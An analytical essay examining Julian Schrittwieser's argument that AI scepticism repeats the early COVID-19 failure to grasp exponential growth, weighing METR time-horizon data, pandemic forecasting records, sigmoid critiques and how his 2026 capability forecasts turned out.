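# Julian Schrittwieser's comparison of AI scepticism with early COVID-19, and his rejection of the AI "bubble"

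## The essay and its argument

"Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" is a short essay on artificial intelligence by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He published it on his personal blog on 27 September 2025. People around him were saying that AI models had stopped improving and that the industry was a "bubble", which reminded him of the first weeks of COVID-19. He says most public figures at the time dismissed a pandemic that anyone could have predicted by extending the trend. He thinks the AI sceptics of 2025 were making the same mistake about another exponential trend.

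Schrittwieser spent ten years at Google DeepMind before he joined Anthropic in October 2024. He is the second author of the 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and the third author of the 2018 *Science* paper on AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi the same way. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at all three board games without knowing the rules in advance. On his X profile, Schrittwieser also lists AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, and work on Google's Gemini models. He therefore knows the technology from having helped build it, but he also works for a company that sells it.

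The "exponential" of the title has an exact meaning. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period, which means that it doubles at regular intervals. If N₀ is the starting amount and T is the doubling time, the amount after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

An imaginary outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every three days will double ten times in thirty days, reaching 100 × 2^10 = 102,400 infections. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends a rule of thumb for anyone who finds these sums hard to picture, which is that ten doublings make roughly a thousandfold increase. An observer who sees 100 new cases in the first three days and expects another 100 every three days after that would predict 1,100 infections, which is too low by a factor of more than ninety. Schrittwieser has in mind this tendency to judge exponential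 growth as if it were linear, which psychologists call exponential growth bias.

### The comparison

Schrittwieser argues that in 2020 politicians, journalists and most public commentators kept treating the pandemic as a remote possibility or a local problem elsewhere, long after the trend had made its timing and scale obvious. He finds the discussion of AI just as strange and picks out two inferences.

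People see that AI can now write programs and design websites but still makes mistakes or goes in the wrong direction, and they conclude that it will never do such work at a human level or will never matter much. Schrittwieser replies that a few years earlier, AI doing these things at all was science fiction. In terms of the formula, the sceptic has looked at N on one date and ignored T.

Other people try two successive models, notice little difference in their own conversations, and conclude that AI has reached a plateau and that "scaling" (improving models by training bigger ones on more data with more computing power) is over. The two releases are too close together to support that conclusion. If some ability doubles every seven months, two models released three months apart differ by a factor of 2^(3/7), or about 1.35, which nobody should expect to notice in a chat.

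Neither inference is any good. Whether the people Schrittwieser was answering had actually relied on them is less clear, because he names nobody.

### The plateau claim after GPT-5

The sceptical talk Schrittwieser was hearing was prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which many users found disappointing after more than two years of anticipation. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, had been arguing since 2022 that the field was hitting a wall. In *GPT-5*, a newsletter post of 9 August, Marcus (2025) wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each looked like a radical advance over the previous model, while GPT-5 was "just the latest incremental advance" and barely better than a rival from the previous month. By 3 September he had written in The New York Times that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" (*The Fever Dream of Imminent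 ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, 2025).

The computer scientist Cal Newport described the technical history behind the plateau claim in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker on 12 August. Companies had improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. When that began to yield smaller improvements, they turned to post-training, which refines the pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to souping up a car you already own. He expected it to bring steady, gradual gains and no more great leaps.

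The same week, *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) in the Financial Times reported that people across Silicon Valley were asking "what if this is as good as it gets?" In the article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likened the moment to the 1980s, when AI products failed to earn money and "the bubble burst". Later that month Fortune (2025) listed the disappointment with GPT-5 among the warning signs for the stock market. By September, commentators were discussing the plateau and the bubble as one subject, which helps explain why Schrittwieser does too.

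Some of this fits Schrittwieser's description. Newport remarks that nobody needed a bar chart to see how much GPT-4 had improved, which is close to judging progress by feel. But he also cites reports that OpenAI's own staff had found the gains from a larger model, code-named Orion, far smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus argues that models fail because they cope badly with problems unlike the ones in their training data, and he thinks more scale will not fix that. By "hitting a wall" he means real progress on some dimensions and none on others. A rising curve on one benchmark doesn't refute that claim, which Schrittwieser doesn't address.

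*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, had made a better-documented reply in August. It objected that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, but remembered how GPT-4 compared with much older technology. GPT-5 could also add only a few points on older tests such as MMLU, a broad quiz of knowledge, on which GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%. But on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of programming, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

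The same article contains a small error that rather supports Schrittwieser's title. The writer measures progress by the length of programming task a model can handle, finds that it rose about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and concedes that this suggests a relative slowdown. But the first rise took 34 months and the second took 29, so the doubling time fell from 6.7 months to 6.1, which means progress on this measure had sped up slightly.

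### The argument in steps

Schrittwieser makes his case in a few paragraphs and numbers nothing. Set out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. In early 2020, extrapolating the exponential trend made the timing and scale of the pandemic obvious.
2. Politicians, journalists and most commentators dismissed it all the same.
3. AI capabilities are following a comparably steady trend.
4. People who dismiss AI progress today are repeating the error of 2020.
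5. So readers should discount talk of a plateau and of a bubble.

The essay covers premises 1 and 2 in a single sentence. It gives no case counts, no doubling time for the virus and no example of a commentator who got it wrong, so readers have to remember the history themselves.

Schrittwieser says even less about the bubble. He uses the word only in the essay's first sentence and gives no revenues, share prices or investment figures. A financial bubble is a period in which asset prices far exceed what the assets' future earnings justify, but all of his evidence concerns capabilities. The half of step 5 about the bubble therefore has no premise of its own.

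The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. If AI is improving along a steady trend, the plateau claim is doubtful regardless of what people believed about COVID in 2020. The COVID comparison mainly explains how so many informed people could be wrong at the same time. That explanation works only if premise 3 is true, since otherwise they wouldn't be wrong.

### The evidence for a steady trend

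Schrittwieser turns first to METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which range from one-second judgements to projects of 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Then they ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

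p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log m))

Here m is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When m equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. This is called the model's time horizon. It was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Across all the leading models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on these was levelling off.

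The best part of the essay is his check of the trend against later models. The strongest model in the first version of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of around 50 minutes. By late September it was seven months old, or one doubling time, so the best models should have reached about 100 minutes. Schrittwieser looked at *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of new measurements, and found that they had passed two hours. GPT-5, supposedly a disappointment, had reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The trend passed a test it could have failed, though the test covered only a couple of models, and METR's researchers trust the slope of their line more than the figure for any one model.

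Schrittwieser cites a second study to show that the trend extends beyond software, the work AI engineers know best. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy and take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. In 47.6% of comparisons, they rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at least as good as the human's.

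Schrittwieser reads this as another case of the same exponential trend. But the OpenAI researchers describe the improvement as "roughly linear", and a share of wins can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%. A linear rise still counts against the claim of a plateau, but it isn't evidence of exponential growth across the economy. The GDPval tasks are also more neatly defined than most jobs, because the request comes with its full context and the model gets one attempt with no conversation.

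### The three forecasts

From these two studies Schrittwieser draws three predictions:

- By mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for a full day of eight working hours.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

He is unapologetic about the method. Extending straight lines on graphs, he says, will probably serve you better than listening to most experts. (An exponential becomes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, as on METR's chart.)

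Schrittwieser's first forecast follows the trend, with perhaps a few weeks of optimism. Eight hours is 1.8 doublings from GPT-5's 137 minutes, and at 207 days per doubling the trend gets there in mid-August 2026. But his wording is less precise than the numbers. A time horizon measures how long a human would need to do the work, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, points out that it "is not the time an agent can work unattended". It also allows the model to fail half the time, which few employers would accept as a day's work. METR's researchers found horizons four to six times shorter when they required 80% success. From that starting point, the same trend reaches eight hours between autumn 2027 and early 2028.

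The other two forecasts rely on GDPval and are harder to judge, because "many industries", "many tasks" and "frequently" have no thresholds. A sympathetic reader and a hostile one could score the forecasts differently from the same results.

### Others who made the comparison

Others besides Schrittwieser have compared AI with the pandemic. Matt Shumer did so in *Something Big Is Happening* (February 2026), and *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post, reports a version by the philosopher Will MacAskill. According to MacAskill, the people who were right about COVID included many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. They predicted worldwide spread while the virus was still in Wuhan and the press was stressing how few cases there were outside China. The blogger is more careful than Schrittwieser.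 He grants that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID and that progress may level off, and argues only that nobody should be very confident of a stall.

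## Early COVID-19: how predictable was the pandemic?

Schrittwieser and MacAskill both rely on the claim that anyone could have predicted the pandemic from a graph, and that most people failed to. It's roughly true that most people failed to, although plenty were worried early. But a graph was enough to predict the pandemic only in March 2020 and perhaps the last days of February, not in the weeks before, when most of the articles that now look foolish came out.

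### Who dismissed it

In April 2020, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander listed examples of poor early media coverage of the coronavirus in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, published on Slate Star Codex. Vox had tweeted "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." In February, The Washington Post advised readers to be wary of an aggressive government response, which might "scapegoat marginalized populations". The Daily Beast complained that the coronavirus was dominating the headlines although it had killed no Americans, while flu was "the real threat".

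In UnHerd the same month, the science writer Tom Chivers added two examples from January. On 24 January Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, warned on Twitter against media overreaction and wrote that the virus had "moderate transmissibility and relatively low pathogenicity". The other was Chivers's own article, "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death". He later admitted that the headline hadn't committed him to anything.

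But others were saying the opposite at the time. In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow cites a poll of 24–26 January in which 37% of Americans were already very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. On 2 February The New York Times reported that many leading infectious disease experts thought a pandemic likely. On 25 February the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that it was no longer a question of if, but of when.

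Yarrow's main target is LessWrong, a forum whose members overlap with the effective altruists MacAskill credits with foresight. The forum's most prominent warning appeared on 28 February, three days after the CDC's. Chivers remembers some bloggers in those circles being weeks ahead of the press, though he grants he may be picking out the ones who turned out to be right. I think the dated posts are better evidence than Chivers's memory, at least for the forum as a whole.

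### Exponential growth bias

While the virus was spreading, psychologists tested the explanation Schrittwieser gives for the dismissals. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments on Americans recruited online in the second half of March, when American cases were doubling about every three days.

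In the first experiment, participants guessed the number of cases on each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses formed an almost straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%, rather than playing down the number of infections in general.

In the second, one group first read a short warning that many people make this mistake and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more. In the third, everyone learned the current count and the doubling time, then estimated the count 15 days ahead. Participants who had to work forward in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated it directly, and again supported distancing more.

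The effects on support were statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024), and they concern attitudes rather than behaviour. Tranter and Vittert (2020), in *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic*, surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States and found that those who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to practise distancing.

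Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it either. For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) ran an online experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in scientific or technical fields. One group had to imagine a country with 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and guess the total after 30 days without a calculator. The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. A second group was given the same growth described as a doubling every three days, and its median guess was 256,000. In a follow-up paper, *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) reported that 83% of the first group and 91% of the second believed most other participants had guessed too low, though most of those who believed this had also guessed too low themselves.

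Other students heard the same growth figures and estimated how long the country would take to reach a million infections. Their median answer, 30 days, was correct. METR is therefore right to quote a doubling time, and Schrittwieser is right to attach dates to his forecasts.

These experiments show that people misjudge a growth rate when one is available to them. The Swiss students read the rate in the question, and the Americans in the first experiment were living through the fastest growth their country had yet seen. In mid-February, however, nobody had a reliable growth rate.

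### What the trend looked like on 20 February

Superforecasters are people whom the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified for their unusually accurate predictions. On 20 February a group of them gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Two weeks after making this forecast, they saw no reason to change their minds, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *New blog*. The count passed 200,000 before the month was up. The stock market, which Alexander calls a giant coordinated attempt to predict the economy, had reached a record high on 12 February.

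The people who wrote the forecasting questions hadn't expected much worse. Good Judgment Open put the same question to the public on 28 January in *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), and the highest answer forecasters could choose was "more than 200,000".

The daily counts explain much of this. Those below come from successive issues of WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) and other WHO bulletins, except the 27 February row, which is from Safe Communities Portugal's *Daily Situation Reports February 2020* (2020).

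| Date (2020) | World | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 9,826 | 9,720 | 106 |
| 13 February | 46,997 | 46,550 | 447 |
| 20 February | 75,748 | 74,675 | 1,073 |
| 27 February | 82,187 | 78,514 | 3,673 |
| 13 March | 132,624 | 80,991 | 51,633 |
| 19 March | 234,073 | 81,300 | 152,773 |

On 20 February WHO reported 548 new cases worldwide, a rise of 0.7% in a day. Compounding that rate until 20 March gives a total of about 94,000 cases, while adding 548 a day gives about 92,000. So a forecaster with no exponential growth bias would have done hardly any better with this series than one with a strong bias. The data were also messy, because China had started counting patients without a laboratory test a week earlier and was now removing them from the count.

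The growth was in the last column. The number of cases outside China rose from 1,073 on the morning of 20 February to 152,773 at the end of 19 March, which is 28.6 days. Rearranging the formula for exponential growth gives the doubling time:

T = t / log₂(N(t)/N₀) = 28.6 / log₂(152,773/1,073) = 28.6 / 7.15 ≈ 4.0 days

China's count rose by only 9% over the same period. The world total combined China's large count, which had nearly stopped growing, with a small count from the rest of the world that was about to double every four days. The total looked flat until the smaller count caught up, so the accuracy of an extrapolation depended on which series it used.

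Anyone who extended even the right series on 20 February would have made a forecast that was far too low. Of the 1,073 cases, 621 were on the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship in Japanese waters. Without the ship there were 452, up from 273 in WHO's report of 13 February and 106 in WHO's *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) of 31 January. Cases were doubling in nearly ten days, a rate that would have produced about 3,600 cases by 20 March, roughly a fortieth of the actual number. Italy had three known cases. Iran had just reported its first two, and both patients had died, which in hindsight suggests that many infections had gone untested.

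Within a week, on 27 February, the count outside China had reached 3,673 cases, with a doubling time of just under four days. At that rate, there would be about 170,000 cases outside China by 20 March, or roughly 250,000 including China's. Excluding the ship's cases, though, the same calculation gives about a million. Anyone who extrapolated that day would have been right to worry but would still have had little idea of the scale.

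Investors and officials were also reacting that week. The S&P 500 share index fell about 7.5% between 14 and 25 February, San Francisco declared a state of emergency on the 25th, and Italy began its first local lockdowns. If the trend ever became obvious, it was then, and many of the people in charge noticed.

From that point on, Schrittwieser's complaint is fair, and it applies to some very good forecasters. According to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), on 13 March, a week before the deadline, the superforecasters still gave only a 13% chance to there being more than 200,000 cases. Eurasia Group's commentary extended the recent daily increase in a straight line to get about 190,000, but warned that the count could easily rise faster. But WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Update #16* (2020) put cases outside China at 51,633 that day, and they were still doubling every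 four days. At that pace, the world total would have reached about 250,000 by the end of 19 March, and WHO counted 234,073.

Specialists also forecast badly. Chivers describes a University of Massachusetts project in which 18 experts, including virologists and epidemiologists, forecast on 16–17 March how many confirmed cases the United States would have by the 29th. Their average forecast was 20,000. The actual count was 122,653, and only three experts had a worst-case estimate that high.

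Two forecasting researchers were meanwhile publicly testing a method close to the one Schrittwieser recommends. In *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) forecast total cases worldwide every ten days, using a statistical model that assumes the recent trend will continue. At the end of January they forecast 209,000 cases by 10 February, almost five times the actual count of just under 43,000. They attributed the error partly to unreliable data and partly to the measures that China and other countries had taken. Their next two forecasts were within 8% of the count, and they took the slowdown as a sign that the virus "would not cause any serious problems", particularly outside mainland China. The method was therefore reassuring just before the virus took off elsewhere. Their margins of error were better than their central forecasts. The 90% range they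 gave on 20 February, for a date ten days away, ran up to about 600,000 cases.

The superforecasters' 3% was their answer to a question about a particular number by a particular date, so it shouldn't be read as their probability of a pandemic. An expert who told The New York Times on 2 February that a pandemic was likely could have given the same answer. Tetlock, quoted in Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*, thought the experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" and perhaps less good at following its course. Schrittwieser called the wrong thing obvious. Many people saw the danger early, but the timing and scale were much harder to predict.

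### Ebola in 2014

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci was among the first writers in the mainstream press to urge people to prepare for COVID. Alexander found nearly the same warnings in her 2014 article about the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which said that global institutions were failing, that nobody understood exponential growth, and that travel restrictions wouldn't be enough if the virus broke out. She also cited a CDC projection of as many as a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000 in the end, and the virus barely spread beyond Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea.

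An essayist in 2015 could have used Ebola to argue that people who extend exponential curves frighten themselves over nothing. That argument would have been as good as Schrittwieser's and would have had the same flaw. Both writers choose a single case from a reference class (the set of past cases against which we judge a new one) because its outcome supports their view. Schrittwieser's choice makes ignoring an alarm look foolish because it leaves out the alarms that proved false.

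There have been too few alarms about epidemics to estimate how often they come true. The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed 774 people and stopped, while the influenza of 1918 killed an estimated 50 million. Petropoulos and Makridakis remark that you can count the comparable epidemics on one hand. It is also unclear whether epidemics are a sensible reference class for AI.

Alexander suggests in Tufekci's defence that the world may have contained Ebola because people like her raised the alarm. In that case, the projection described a real danger and helped to avert it. This is plausible, and the failure of the 209,000 forecast after China's emergency measures looks like another example. But the defence doesn't help Schrittwieser much. If people can change a trend by reacting to it, extending the trend is a poor way to predict where it will end, even when the warning is sound. Anyone can also make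 this defence after a false alarm, and it is very hard to check.

### Acting on a modest probability

Alexander doesn't count Ebola as a failed prediction, because he thinks Tufekci was saying only that the outbreak might be terrible and that people should prepare. Similarly, he argues that the COVID pandemic was hard to predict in mid-February, and that people's mistake was to hear that it probably wouldn't happen and act as if it definitely wouldn't.

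His best example is the journalist Kelsey Piper. On 6 February she wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play", then published an article urging readers to stock up on essential food and supplies. Although her prediction was wrong, her advice was excellent, because it took into account both the probability of a catastrophe and the harm it would do. Chivers makes the same point with Russian roulette, which sensible people refuse to play despite an 83% chance of surviving. If there was a 10% chance of a catastrophe in February 2020, some burdensome precautions were already worth taking.

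I find this more convincing than the story about exponentials, but Chivers points out that someone who keeps warning about 10% risks will look stupid nine times out of ten, which is one reason officials and journalists keep quiet. The lesson also depends on having a good estimate of the probability. Alexander's 10% is an illustration, and if the true figure had been one in a million, the people who dismissed the risk would have been right.

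Schrittwieser takes COVID to show that people should believe the curve. Alexander argues that even people who doubt the curve have to act. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI progress will soon stall should still prepare for the other 20%, and would be wrong only to plan as if that chance were zero. Neither Ebola nor the superforecasters' 3% estimate undermines this version of the analogy. However, it is weaker than the version Schrittwieser needs, because it gives sceptics a reason to prepare for further progress but no reason to think a plateau is less likely.

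## From infections to AI capabilities: does the comparison hold?

Infected people infect others, so new infections are proportional to existing ones and the growth is exponential. The same mechanism determines where the growth ends. If each patient infects R others when nobody is immune, an outbreak starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R of the population has become immune, which is 60% for R = 2.5. Epidemiologists had only rough estimates of R in February 2020, but they knew which quantities they had to estimate.

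METR's trend has no such explanation, because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 in the way that one infection produces another. OpenAI built GPT-5 with more computing power and new training methods, and time horizons kept doubling because several companies kept paying for both. If the money or the ideas ran out, growth would stop, however capable the existing models were. Premise 3 therefore needs a reason to think that whatever has kept the trend steady will continue, which an epidemiologist already has from the way infections spread.

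### AI that speeds up AI research

By late 2026 there was a good reply to this. AI models were doing a growing share of AI research, so better models were helping to produce the next ones. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

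The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic, which was going public at the time, also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, but outsiders still can't check the most important part of the case.

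Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the estimate is right. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so their growth rates add. If software used to supply half of the progress, and the total doubles while compute grows no faster than before, software must now improve three times as fast (from ½ to 1½). If it used to supply two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. But finding software improvements requires experiments as well as people, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra settles on about ten times.

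Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but from this Kwa (2026) concluded in July only that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed even with that. Nobody has a good measurement of the speed-up yet.

If METR is right, AI progress has become more like the spread of a virus since Schrittwieser wrote his essay. The feedback from better models to faster research can't explain the steady trend he was extending, though, because METR thinks other factors played a larger role as late as the end of 2025. The feedback also produces a different curve from the early stage of an epidemic, when each patient infects about as many people as the last one and the doubling time stays constant. If better models speed up research, the doubling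 time gets shorter, and extending a straight line on METR's chart will give forecasts that are too low.

Some factors also slow progress. Cotra points out that as improvements get harder to find, AI must give researchers an ever larger boost just to maintain the new pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

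### What goes on the vertical axis

At a 2024 talk by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the objection came up that it "depends on what you're putting on the y-axis". Countries could count infections in 2020, even if they did it badly, but AI capability has no natural unit. The same progress can therefore look exponential on one scale and slow on another.

If a model works through a task in steps and gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and with 99.5% after 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time. If the error rate halved every seven months, task length would grow exponentially, but a plot of accuracy would show the same improvement as a curve flattening towards 100%, which might well be called a plateau.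 GDPval's win rate also cannot exceed 100%.

METR measures difficulty in human working time, which at least means something to an employer. This choice holds up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time matters more for Schrittwieser's argument, but a forecast of "eight hours" also requires the horizon itself to be accurate.

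A bigger problem is that these are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on an expanded set of tasks, some much longer and more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. For instance, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

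This resembles the situation of 20 February 2020, when a flat Chinese count hid rapid growth elsewhere. Because cases add up, the faster-growing count was going to dominate the total within weeks, whatever happened in China. But when a job needs two skills, the slower one limits the pace. A researcher who can run experiments ten times faster still has to decide which ones are worth running. So rapid improvement on checkable tasks is compatible with much slower growth in what AI can do for an employer, at least until models learn judgement too.

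### Where the curve bends

Epidemics, including COVID, eventually flatten, so Schrittwieser's example of seemingly endless growth is a process that stops. Marcus calls the general mistake of assuming that such growth will continue the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby that weighs 7.5 pounds at birth and doubles its weight in five months would weigh a trillion pounds at fifteen if it kept growing at that rate.

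But the existence of a ceiling is little comfort unless it is a low one. In February 2020 the ceiling for COVID was most of humanity. The useful question about AI is how high its ceiling is, and early data can't answer it. On a logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

r(1 − N/K)

where N is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the very start. Take GPT-5, with a horizon of 2.28 hours, and suppose that progress will stop at 100 hours. Growth has then slowed by only 2.3%, which stretches a doubling time of 207 days to 212. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, the doubling time stretches by about an hour. Both changes are far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the doubling time, so nobody could have told these two futures apart. A ceiling of four hours would have been visible, because it would have stretched the doubling time to about 480 days.

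In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, University of Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. They estimated that the inflection point, where growth in hours stops speeding up and starts slowing down, came on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison isn't fair, as they admit. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. On their scale, misjudging a two-hour horizon by a tenth counts as a larger error than overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and it has an extra parameter to fit them with.

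Their explanation of the trend is better than their curve. They suggest that overall ability is the product of two technologies, the base model and the "reasoning" that companies began training into models in 2024, each with its own sigmoid. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids keeps rising steeply until the last component passes its inflection point, and then flattens. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is betting that researchers will keep finding breakthroughs as big as reasoning, which seems to me a fair description. Ge and colleagues say they want to offer a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, but the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the less cautious title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

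Scott Alexander ranked the paper first in a mock hall of fame of sigmoids that people had spotted too early, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). The next model had landed far above the fitted curve. The curve was already out of date when the preprint appeared. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of an hour and a half to two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. But in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours. The preprint's list of models stops in November. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

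Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. That fits the Pennsylvania team's explanation, but reasoning had much more room to improve than their simple curve predicted.

Still, premise 4 doesn't describe these critics. Unlike the Swiss students, who judged exponential growth as if it were linear, they knew what an exponential looks like and had a reason to expect this one to end, though they were wrong about when.

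Alexander also suggests that people who don't know what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule he calls Lindy's law. Suppose you come across a trend at a random moment in its life. If it is seven years old and has less than two years left, you must have arrived in its last two-ninths, which has a 22% chance of happening. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so he gives the trend a 22% chance of ending within two years.

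The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, it was 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the same rule gives a 55% chance that it will end within two years. People also don't come across trends at random moments, since they tend to write about them when something dramatic has happened. Alexander's other examples, UN birth-rate projections and solar power forecasts, are both cases where a trend lasted longer than forecasters expected. The 2014 Ebola epidemic was the opposite case, a trend that ended sooner than forecasters expected.

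He does restrict the rule to cases of real ignorance, and asks anyone who knows better to produce a model. That is a reasonable demand of people who are sure there will be a plateau, and equally of people who are sure there won't. Even 22% is too high to justify Schrittwieser's word "obvious".

### How the forecasts have done

Schrittwieser's first forecast was that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's long-run trend would have reached that point in mid-August. A doubling time of 5.9 months moves the date up to the end of June, and one of four months to mid-March, so "mid-2026" assumed only a little acceleration. There was already evidence of greater acceleration, as ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024.

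By METR's measure, the forecast came true early, in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may not have reached the forecast eight hours, but even 5.3 hours was ahead of the seven-month trend. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, already allowing for some acceleration, but by March thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

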